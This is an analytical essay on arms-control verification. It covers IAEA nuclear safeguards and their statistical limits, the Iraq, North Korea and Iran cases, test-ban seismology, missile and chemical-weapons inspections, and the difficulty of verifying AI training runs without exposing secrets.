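Spent fuel from an ordinary power reactor is about 1% plutonium, so a plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes a year handles about 8,000 kg of plutonium. The IAEA expects the error in a plutonium reprocessing plant's material balance to be about 1%, which for this plant is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The 80 kg is one standard deviation, so the gap between the loss inspectors can detect through accounting and the amount a bomb requires is even wider. In the example above, a plant with no theft would show a loss of 40 kg or more in about 31% of years, so nobody could treat a loss of that size as proof of theft.

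To have only one false alarm in every hundred years when a state takes nothing, inspectors would have to set the limit at 2.33 standard deviations, or about 186 kg. A state would then have to take about 289 kg, or about 36 significant quantities, to have a 90% chance of exceeding the limit. If it took only 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would be 1.3%, compared with 1% if it took nothing.

Accounting works better in smaller plants, because the error shrinks with the amount of material. It also works better for uranium, which plants can measure more accurately. The table shows how much material a plant can handle in a year before accounting alone stops being reliable, based on the IAEA's expected errors. Reliable here means a 90% chance of noticing the loss of one significant quantity, with a 1% false alarm rate.

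| Type of plant | Expected error | Most it can handle in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | About 220 kg of plutonium |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | About 440 kg of plutonium |
| Low-enriched uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | About 6,900 kg of uranium-235 |
| Low-enriched uranium enrichment | 0.2% | About 10,400 kg of uranium-235 |

By this standard, the 800-tonne plant is about 36 times too large. The estimates of expected error date from the 1970s, and a modern plant may do better. But even with half the error, accounting would reliably detect only losses of about 144 kg or more.

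A plant can improve on this by calculating the balance more often. If the 800-tonne plant did so every month, and the error shrank in proportion to the plutonium handled between balances, the standard deviation would be about 6.7 kg. Inspectors would then have a 90% chance of noticing a sudden loss of 24 kg, down from 289 kg but still three significant quantities.

A patient thief could still take 0.7 kg a month, or about 8 kg over the year. Adding up the monthly results helps detect this only if the errors are random. Twelve independent errors of 6.7 kg partly cancel out, leaving an error of about 23 kg for the year. If a faulty gauge misreads a tank in the same direction every month, the errors add up to 80 kg again.

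Large plants therefore need the other measures. Somebody who steals plutonium has to carry it through a door or send it through a pipe, and cameras, radiation detectors and inspections of the building give inspectors a chance to notice. Unlike accounting, these checks work about equally well whether the plant handles 200 kg a year or 8,000 kg, but they cover only the exits inspectors know about.

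### Iraq and North Korea

All the checks so far concern places that a state has declared. Iraq showed that such checks can reveal little about what a state is doing elsewhere. During the 1980s inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad, and the reactor fuel there matched Iraq's declaration. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations Security Council required it to let inspectors search anywhere.

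Inspectors found a large weapons programme. Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium in several ways, including with calutrons, huge electromagnetic machines that the United States had used in the Second World War and that other countries considered obsolete. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter. In September 1991 a team found documents about bomb design. When the team refused to give them back, Iraqi guards held its members in a car park for four days.

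Iraq declared its reactor fuel correctly but left much else out of its declaration. Better measurements at the reactor would not have revealed the omissions. A state can also pass every inspection until it decides to use its declared material for a bomb. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel for a bomb, but the war interrupted it.

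In North Korea, inspectors found the problem themselves. In May 1992 the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors took samples from the equipment and the waste, and from these the laboratories could work out when the separation had happened.

Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 every 14.35 years. Separating the plutonium removes the americium, so the amount starts again from zero. If t is the number of years since the separation, then, ignoring the americium's own slow decay:

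americium-241 / plutonium-241 = 2^(t / 14.35) − 1

The ratio is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. A single separation should give a single date, but the samples gave several between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from the same work.

The analysis showed that the declaration was wrong, but not whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or enough for a bomb. To find out, the IAEA asked to visit two sites that, based on satellite pictures, seemed to store undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sampling had worked very well for testing the declaration's correctness, but inspectors needed access to new sites to test its completeness.

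### The Additional Protocol and conclusions about whole countries

The IAEA responded in 1993 with a reform programme that led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which states can choose to sign in addition to their ordinary safeguards agreement.

A state with an Additional Protocol has to declare much more than its nuclear material, including uranium mines, factories that make parts for enrichment machines, certain kinds of nuclear research, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to visit these places and take environmental samples, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. Such rules would have let inspectors into the neighbouring buildings at Tuwaitha in Iraq.

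Even with more access, inspectors would not easily find a hidden enrichment plant. Miller estimated that a centrifuge plant able to produce 25 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year would cover about 500 square metres, roughly the size of a supermarket, and use less than 100 kilowatts of electricity. Very little uranium would escape into the air outside. The plant could be smaller still if it were fed partly enriched uranium.

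The IAEA therefore tries to look at a country as a whole. Its analysts work out every technically plausible path to a bomb, without judging whether the government wants one. For example, a state might divert declared spent fuel, secretly reprocess it at a declared plant, and make plutonium metal at a hidden workshop. Inspectors need to detect only one of these steps, because the state has to complete them all. They may notice the missing fuel even if they can't find the workshop.

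At the end of each year, the IAEA draws a conclusion about each state. If the state has an Additional Protocol and analysts find no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For other states, it can usually conclude only that the declared material remained in peaceful use, which it could have concluded about Iraq every year under the old system.

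According to the IAEA, inspectors carried out more than 3,000 activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. That averages a little more than two per location. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states and reached a conclusion for 175 of them. Of the 137 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, 75 received the broader conclusion. The IAEA was still evaluating whether another 61 had undeclared material or activities.

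The 15 states without any conclusion all had an old form of agreement for countries with little or no nuclear material. The IAEA's governing board decided in 2005 that this form was a weakness because it gives inspectors too little information and access. These states are probably of little concern, but the IAEA has no good way to confirm that.

### Are the numbers strict enough?

Cochran argues that the IAEA's numbers are much too lenient. He wrote for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that had proposed cutting the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. The group estimated that a technically advanced state could make a small bomb, equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT, from 1 kg of plutonium.

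By the same estimates, a state with low technical ability would need about 6 kg for a bomb with the force of 20,000 tonnes of TNT, about as powerful as the one that destroyed Nagasaki. A significant quantity of 8 kg would leave 2 kg for losses, which seems reasonable. The factor of eight depends on assuming both an expert bomb-maker and a small bomb.

Lowering the 8 kg figure would also make little difference at an 800-tonne reprocessing plant, where accounting can't detect the loss of 8 kg, let alone 1 kg. It would matter more for laboratories and small stores, where inspectors can count or measure everything but now give little attention to amounts well below 8 kg.

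Cochran has a stronger point about time. He accepts the IAEA's estimate that a prepared state could shape the metal parts of a bomb in seven to ten days. He estimates that scientists at Los Alamos took nine days or less to make the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb. But the IAEA's goal is to detect the diversion of such metal within one month. A state that took the metal the day after an inspection could finish the parts about three weeks before the inspectors came back.

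He adds that inspectors visit less often than the goals require, because the IAEA lacks money and some member states resist. The problem is worse at large reprocessing plants, where normal accounting differences amount to 0.5–1% of the plutonium. He estimates that this would let a state divert a significant quantity within about a month without detection.

The main reply is that the numbers were meant as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as guarantees. As Cochran himself explains, a group of technical advisers proposed them as such in 1977, and the IAEA accepted them on that basis. Safeguards are also meant partly to deter. A government thinking about diversion has to consider the risk of being caught, even if detection is uncertain.

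This reply is convincing when a state needs to keep a secret for a long time. If the state has to take a little material every month, and each time has an independent 30% chance of being caught, it has about a 99% chance of being caught within a year.

Deterrence is much less convincing for a state that has everything ready and needs only ten days to make a bomb. Such a state may not care if inspectors discover the theft in the fourth week. The IAEA also calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable", so nobody can check whether the system deters enough.

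Inspecting every week instead of every month would help, but Cochran doubts it would be enough. Even a month is too short for the IAEA to write a report, for its board to refer the matter to the Security Council, and for diplomats to persuade the state to stop. If Cochran is right, inspections cannot provide timely warning for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready to use. It would be safer for countries without nuclear weapons not to keep a bomb's worth of such material.

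### Iran since June 2025

Of all the countries that have promised not to build a bomb, Iran has the largest stock of highly enriched uranium that inspectors have not verified. Inspectors began losing information and access well before the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol, which it had signed but never ratified. It also stopped sending the IAEA early plans of new plants and stopped letting inspectors into the workshops that make centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Since then the IAEA has been unable to say how many centrifuges Iran has.

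On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by failing for years to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. That same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to see it on June 13 but cancelled the visit when Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day. The United States bombed three sites on June 22. By the end of the month, the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

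The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. At 60%, the stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The uranium is in uranium hexafluoride, a pure compound, so its conversion time is one to three weeks.

The IAEA's detection goal is one month. Its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that the agency reminded Iran of this on July 30, 2025, when the check was already overdue. By mid-November 2026, the check was 16 months overdue.

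In September 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant and four other undamaged facilities that autumn, but none of the bombed ones. On November 20 the IAEA's board asked Grossi to report on Iran's uranium, including its location, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

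Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium probably survived the June strikes, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran had stored some of it in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. In early 2026, satellite pictures showed vehicles regularly driving around the entrance, but couldn't show what they were carrying. The IAEA asked to check the tunnels, and Iran refused. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped altogether for a time.

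Inspectors returned to Bushehr in June 2026. Bushehr was also the only place they inspected in the quarter before the board's November meeting, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). They have not entered any of the bombed sites since June 2025.

IAEA inspectors have never seen the new Isfahan plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report of November 13 in which the agency admits it doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel complex. Iran declared the plant, but the declaration is of little use to inspectors until they know where the plant is.

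Iran blames the attacks, and wrote to the IAEA in February 2026 that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and would conflict with its essential security. PressTV's *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, reports that the government also called it "irrational" to expect normal inspections under continuous aggression. In November Iran's envoy to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect and blame the victim, according to PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iranian officials have also said the damage to their plants has stopped enrichment.

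These reasons are partly valid. Inspectors left because of the bombing, and the IAEA acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. But the agency insists that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the agency's board in November 2026 that, according to Grossi, no technical obstacle now keeps inspectors away from the bombed sites.

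Danger at the sites also doesn't explain why Iran has not sent the written report it owes on the uranium and the damaged plants, since the report would not require a visit. Iran may fear that the report would help somebody choose targets. That fear would be understandable, but without the report, others can't tell whether a government is hiding uranium to protect it from attack or to make a bomb.

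Even if Iran readmits inspectors tomorrow, they will have difficulty accounting for all the uranium. They have lost continuity of knowledge, so they can't rely on old seals and will have to find and measure the uranium again. Some containers may lie under collapsed tunnels, and others may have leaked. If inspectors find 400 kg, they will still be missing 41 kg, which at 60% enrichment is almost exactly one significant quantity. It could be in the rubble or in a workshop they don't know about.

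## Why some inspection regimes work and others are refused or never used

Like Iran, the Soviet Union resisted inspection partly for fear of what inspectors might learn. In early 1963 it was negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests with the United States and Britain. It offered three inspections a year on its territory, and the United States asked for seven. The treaty the three countries signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that seemed to need inspectors. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week.

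### Three inspections or seven

An underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does. When scientists from both sides met in Geneva in 1958, they had data from only one underground nuclear test. They hoped to tell explosions from earthquakes by the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, while an earthquake should make it first move down at some stations. But background noise often hid the first movement, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of doubtful events and look for signs of a test.

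In 1959 Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like explosions of 5 kilotons (5,000 tonnes of TNT). Richards and Zavales note that the true number was about zero. By 1962 better records had cut the American estimate for the Soviet Union to 10 to 15 doubtful events a year, counting only those of magnitude 4.75 or more.

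These estimates mattered more than the difference between three and seven inspections. Suppose the Soviet Union held one secret test in a year with 12 doubtful earthquakes, and inspectors chose events at random and always recognised a test. Three inspections would have had a 23% chance of catching it, and seven a 54% chance. With 300 doubtful earthquakes, the chances would have been about 1% and 2%. With five tests among 12 earthquakes, three inspections would have had a 68% chance of catching at least one, and seven a 96% chance. Developing a new weapon usually takes several tests, so even three inspections could have been a real deterrent.

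*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) calls both numbers political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. Washington had earlier asked for 20 inspections, and President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes a misunderstanding that made agreement harder. Soviet officials believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections in informal talks without an interpreter, but Dean insisted he had offered eight to ten. In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew even the offer of two or three.

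Khrushchev had long said that inspectors would be spies. His concern was real, since he later wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." Richards and Zavales also doubt that the Senate would have approved a complete ban, even if Kennedy and Khrushchev had agreed on how many inspections to allow.

### Detecting a test today

Seismologists have to detect seismic waves, work out which readings at different stations belong to the same event, locate the event, and decide what caused it. The last step was the weakest in 1963. Seismologists solved that problem during the 1960s, too late for the negotiators, by comparing body waves, which travel through the earth's deep interior, with surface waves, which travel along its surface. When an earthquake and an explosion produce equally strong body waves, the earthquake's surface waves are on average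 more than six times as large.

Seismologists can also classify about 90% of events with a magnitude of at least 4.5 as earthquakes by their location, because they are either more than 30 km deep or more than 25 km out at sea. Comparing the waves was enough to identify the other 10%.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear tests. Its organisation, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network that detects waves in the ground, sound in the oceans, and very low-frequency sound in the air. Other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can prove that an explosion was nuclear, although a well-sealed test may release almost none. According to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026), the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. It detected all six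 tests that North Korea has declared.

The size of a test is harder to judge than the strength of its waves, because some kinds of rock carry the energy better than others. Richards and Zavales give formulas for two test sites, where m is the magnitude and Y is the force of the explosion in kilotons:

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

Eastern Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

A magnitude of 4.75 therefore corresponds to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 kilotons in Kazakhstan. In 1960 American experts thought it meant about 19 kilotons everywhere.

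A country can also muffle a test by decoupling, which means setting it off in a large cavity so that the surrounding rock springs back instead of cracking. In 1959 the physicist Albert Latter calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300, while a panel of American scientists expected about ten. In 1966 the United States tried it with a 380-tonne nuclear explosion in a salt cavity and weakened the signal by a factor of about 70. But an earlier and much larger nuclear explosion had made that cavity, and a country trying to cheat could hardly make one that way in secret.

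A current dispute centres on decoupling. In February 2026 the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and China denied it. An American official put the magnitude at about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart that day, but they were far below the size at which the network can identify a nuclear test.

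If the formula for Kazakhstan held for such a small event in China, a magnitude of 2.75 would mean an explosion of about 5 tonnes of TNT. If somebody had muffled the explosion as well as the Americans did in 1966, the same magnitude would mean about 380 tonnes. The event could also have been a small earthquake. The seismic record alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened, and VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, points out that the CTBTO can't investigate further without on-site inspections.

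The treaty allows such inspections only once it enters into force, and nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it first, including China and the United States, have not done so. Experts are already practising for these inspections. In November 2026 about 250 of them from more than 60 countries took part in an exercise in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

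On September 30, 2026, the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to recognise small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). The explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled test, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026).

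### Counting missiles

Missile inspections succeeded because negotiators found ways to show inspectors very little. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but trucks carried these missiles and could move them at night.

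The main difficulty was telling banned missiles from permitted ones. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had an identical first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. American inspectors therefore lived outside the gate of the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived outside a plant in Utah. The Americans could measure any vehicle large enough to carry an SS-20 and X-ray part of the missile inside its container. The X-ray showed enough to rule out an SS-20 without revealing the rest of the SS-25's design.

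An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one, so inspectors at the missile bases could hold a neutron detector against a closed container and check that the radiation pattern matched a single warhead. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The inspections ended in 2001, on the treaty's schedule. When the United States later accused Russia of building a new banned missile, it had to rely on its own intelligence. It left the treaty in 2019.

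The START treaties limited long-range weapons instead of abolishing them, so inspectors had to count the weapons that remained. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, each country could deploy at most 1,550 warheads by the treaty's counting rules and make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, their hosts told them how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the hosts opened its nose so the inspectors could count the objects inside, which were covered to hide their shape. If the hosts said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it for neutrons.

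If one missile in ten carries more warheads than its owner declares, a single random inspection has a 10% chance of finding one. Ten inspections a year raise the chance to 65% after one year and 88% after two. The owner has to declare its figures before it knows which missile the inspectors will choose, so it cannot correct the figure for that missile alone.

Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them restart, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. President Putin complained that the United States wanted to inspect Russian bases while helping Ukraine attack them. Russia now thought it more dangerous to show its missiles, though they were no harder to count than before.

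By the time New START expired on February 5, 2026, the United States and Russia had not inspected each other's weapons for almost six years. In September 2025 Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for another year, but his offer did not include inspections. According to *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026), the expiry removed the last binding transparency arrangement for American and Russian strategic weapons. Each country now has to rely on satellites and spies, which are good at counting silos but can't count the warheads inside a missile.

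### Chemical plants and challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, reaches much further into ordinary business. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched member states destroy about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, a job that ended in 2023. They also visit commercial plants, because a factory that makes pesticides or plastics may be able to make ingredients for nerve gas.

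The convention sorts chemicals into lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. Companies declare the chemicals they make above certain amounts. Inspectors then compare the declaration with the equipment and records, and sometimes take samples. At plants handling chemicals on the second most dangerous list, they usually give at least 48 hours' notice and stay for up to four days. At less sensitive plants, they give five days' notice and stay for one day.

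Before the pandemic, the OPCW inspected about 240 industrial sites a year out of about 5,000 that were open to inspection. The average site could therefore expect a visit about once every 20 years, although inspectors visit the more dangerous sites more often. Companies accept these visits partly because the inspectors limit what they learn. The inspectors' chemical analyser can run in a "blinded" mode that compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and reports only the matches, so they can look for nerve gas without learning the recipe for a new medicine.

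Inspectors make routine visits only to declared sites. The convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop a request only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. On paper this is one of the strongest inspection rights in any arms treaty, but no state has ever used it.

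One reason is the risk of finding nothing. The accused state can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors land before letting them into the site. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a building contains a nerve gas workshop, and that if the workshop exists, its owners have an even chance of clearing it out in time. Inspectors will find proof only 40% of the time. If they find nothing, the accuser should still be 67% sure, but most other governments will probably treat the result as an acquittal. The accuser will also have revealed which building it was watching, and may face a challenge in return.

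In March 2018 somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia, whose declared chemical weapons stockpile the OPCW had certified as destroyed six months earlier. Britain asked the OPCW to confirm what the poison was, but no country demanded a challenge inspection in Russia. This is understandable, since a laboratory that makes a few grams can be very small and would be hard to find in a country as large as Russia.

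### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it. Its Biopreparat network, which looked like a civilian drug industry, employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. The West learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

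Inspectors would have struggled to discover it. Daley, drawing on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, notes that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Inspectors also cannot keep accounts of germs as they do of plutonium. Bacteria that double every hour increase about 17-million-fold in a day, so a state could destroy its whole stock before a visit and regrow it from a single hidden tube.

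From 1995 to 2001 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspicious ones to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose the secrets of American drug companies and of its biodefence programme. Stricter visits would have caught more cheats but also exposed more secrets, so addressing one objection would have made the other worse. Other governments were also fighting over export controls, and some wanted weaker visits than the draft proposed.

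The protocol's supporters could reply that imperfect visits still make cheating harder. A state with a fake drug factory would have to keep false production records, train its staff to lie, and repeat the deception at every visit. Visits would probably have made a programme as large as Biopreparat riskier to run, though they would have done little against a few people in one laboratory.

In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He didn't explain in the speech what data the system would examine or who would run it. Daley notes that eleven months later the convention still had no standing verification system. An AI system could plausibly help by searching scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for suspicious patterns.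 But if it flagged a vaccine factory, inspectors would still have to go inside, and governments have not agreed to that.

### Why there may be no acceptable level of inspection

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) offers a theory that fits many of these cases. Two rivals who both build weapons often end up poorer and no safer than before, so they should prefer to agree not to build them. The usual explanation for why they don't agree is that each fears the other will cheat. A state can let inspectors in to show that it is not cheating, so Coe and Vaynman ask why states so often refuse.

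In their model, one state may secretly build a weapon and the other watches. A deal has to make honesty worth more than cheating. Leaving out the model's discount for future gains, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the other side can offer as a reward for honesty, G is the gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right-hand side is what the cheat can expect to gain.

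Suppose S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1. If the effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, inspectors need a detection probability of at least 44%. If better technology raises that chance of success to 15%, they need at least 76%. Inspection therefore has to be much closer when a state can build the weapon quickly.

There is also an upper limit on how open inspections can be. Inspectors who look for a forbidden weapon may learn where the air defences are or how few shells the army has left. If they learn enough, the watching state may do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. Suppose this happens once inspections are open enough to detect 60% of violations. A deal is then possible in the first case, with a detection probability between 44% and 60%. In the second case, no level of inspection works, because any inspections open enough to reassure the watching state would be too dangerous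 for the state being inspected.

Iraq in the 1990s is their most striking example. Inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security service that had hidden his weapons programmes and also protected his life. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors even though it had suspended its programmes by 1996, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

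The table applies the same comparison to other cases.

| Rule | Can outsiders see a violation? | What a visit could reveal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on large warships, 1922 to mid-1930s | Yes, since ships took years to build in the open | Little, since nobody needed to visit | Treaties without inspections |
| Ban on underground tests, 1963 | Experts thought they often could not | Soviet military weakness | No ban |
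| Ban on medium-range missiles, 1987 | Not reliably, since the missiles moved | Designs of permitted missiles | Limited inspections |
| Ban on chemical weapons | Rarely | Commercial processes | Routine inspections, but no challenges |
| Ban on biological weapons | Very rarely | Drug processes and defensive research | No inspections |

Coe and Vaynman support the theory with government records. In the early 1930s, for example, British officials opposed inspections of land and air forces because the inspections would show France how weak Britain was. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for medium-range missiles, then decided it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The final treaty became possible partly because Soviet leaders concluded that inspections would embarrass their generals without weakening the country.

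The theory convincingly explains why states refuse particular inspections, but it is harder to test as a general law. Nobody can independently measure how dangerous an inspection would be, so analysts can easily call the danger severe whenever talks fail. Historians such as Nancy Gallagher give more weight to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents win because the trade-off is usually severe, so neither side will accept inspections strict enough to satisfy the other's hawks.

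The test-ban talks support both views, since Khrushchev feared exposure and Kennedy lacked votes. Bad science was a third cause, because Romney's estimate made the lowest acceptable level of inspection look far higher than it was. The main version of Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that honest states never set off false alarms, which were what worried the seismologists. Coe and Vaynman say a modest number of false alarms would not change their results, but a high rate makes a deal harder to sustain.

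### Showing inspectors less

For inspections that fail because they reveal too much, Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying. This works only if both sides trust the inspector, and they might not, given that there were CIA agents among the inspectors in Iraq.

Another remedy is managed access, which lets the host protect secrets during a visit. In a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host may cover equipment, switch off computers, remove papers, and limit inspectors to rooms they choose at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to address their suspicions in other ways. Managed access can also hide small violations along with legitimate secrets. For example, if inspectors may enter ten of a building's 100 rooms, they have a 42% chance of entering at least one room used for forbidden work if it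 occupies five rooms, but only a 10% chance if it occupies one.

A treaty that required countries to dismantle nuclear warheads would need a stricter check, one that proved the objects being dismantled were real warheads. I-Connect007's *For Nuclear Weapons Reduction, a Way to Verify Without Revealing* explains that measuring the radiation outside a warhead isn't enough, because a fake could give off the same radiation. Measurements of the inside can expose a fake, but they also reveal the warhead's materials and shape, which every nuclear power keeps secret.

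An information barrier is a device that makes the secret measurement of a warhead and shows only a green or red light. American and Russian scientists built prototypes in the 1990s. But both sides have to trust the same device. The warhead's owner worries that it secretly records the data, and the inspector worries that it has a hidden switch that turns the light green.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that needs no secret electronics. Neutrons would pass through the warhead to a set of detectors that the owner had already loaded with counts. The owner would load 700 counts where a real warhead should let 300 neutrons through, and 550 where it should let 450 through. A real warhead would bring every detector to about 1,000, which reveals nothing about the design, while a fake would leave totals that vary from detector to detector.

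The inspector decides at random which set of detectors to use on the suspect object and which on a reference warhead, to keep the owner from loading the detectors to suit a fake. Inspectors still need a reference warhead that everyone knows is real. They might take one from a missile picked at random at a base, since a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. No treaty has yet used either method to check that a country is dismantling warheads.

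### Does better monitoring help or hurt?

Daley argues that AI will make inspection harder, and warns that the evidence inspectors need is often mixed with secrets. Better tools for analysing that evidence also extract more secrets from it. Daley also warns that no instrument can determine how much checking is enough, because that is a political decision.

If the United States and China agreed to declare any AI training run above a certain size, an inspector might check compliance by asking how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected, and how busy they are. The answers could also show how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power in a crisis. An analyst who combined even a summary of them with satellite pictures and job advertisements might learn how often a laboratory runs experiments. The inspected country would also have to worry about what future AI systems could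 learn from data it had handed over years before.

Daley thinks these problems make one another worse. Fear of spying leads a country to share less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement cite that doubt and demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. A better monitoring tool could therefore make agreement less likely.

A better inspection tool can reveal less secret information overall, but it does not necessarily do so. Suppose inspectors need ten kinds of record to detect a forbidden training run, and each kind reveals one unit of secret information. If a better tool needs only three kinds but reveals two units from each, the total falls from ten units to six. If it reveals five units from each, the total rises to 15. Daley offers no measurements to show which case is more realistic.

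Cold War satellites also give some reason for optimism. They greatly improved American and Soviet spying, and Coe and Vaynman credit them with making the first agreement on strategic missiles possible in 1972. Neither side needed the other's permission to use them, so better pictures reduced the demand for inspections. Daley's argument is strongest where a country has to hand over data voluntarily and the other side can keep it. An agreement to delete the data would help if the country that shared it could confirm the deletion.

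Daley proposes "filterability", which means that the inspected country can separate the evidence of compliance from its other secrets and check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The blinded chemical analyser and the X-ray machine at Votkinsk partly allowed this. Daley concedes that nobody yet knows whether it can work for AI data centres against a determined state.

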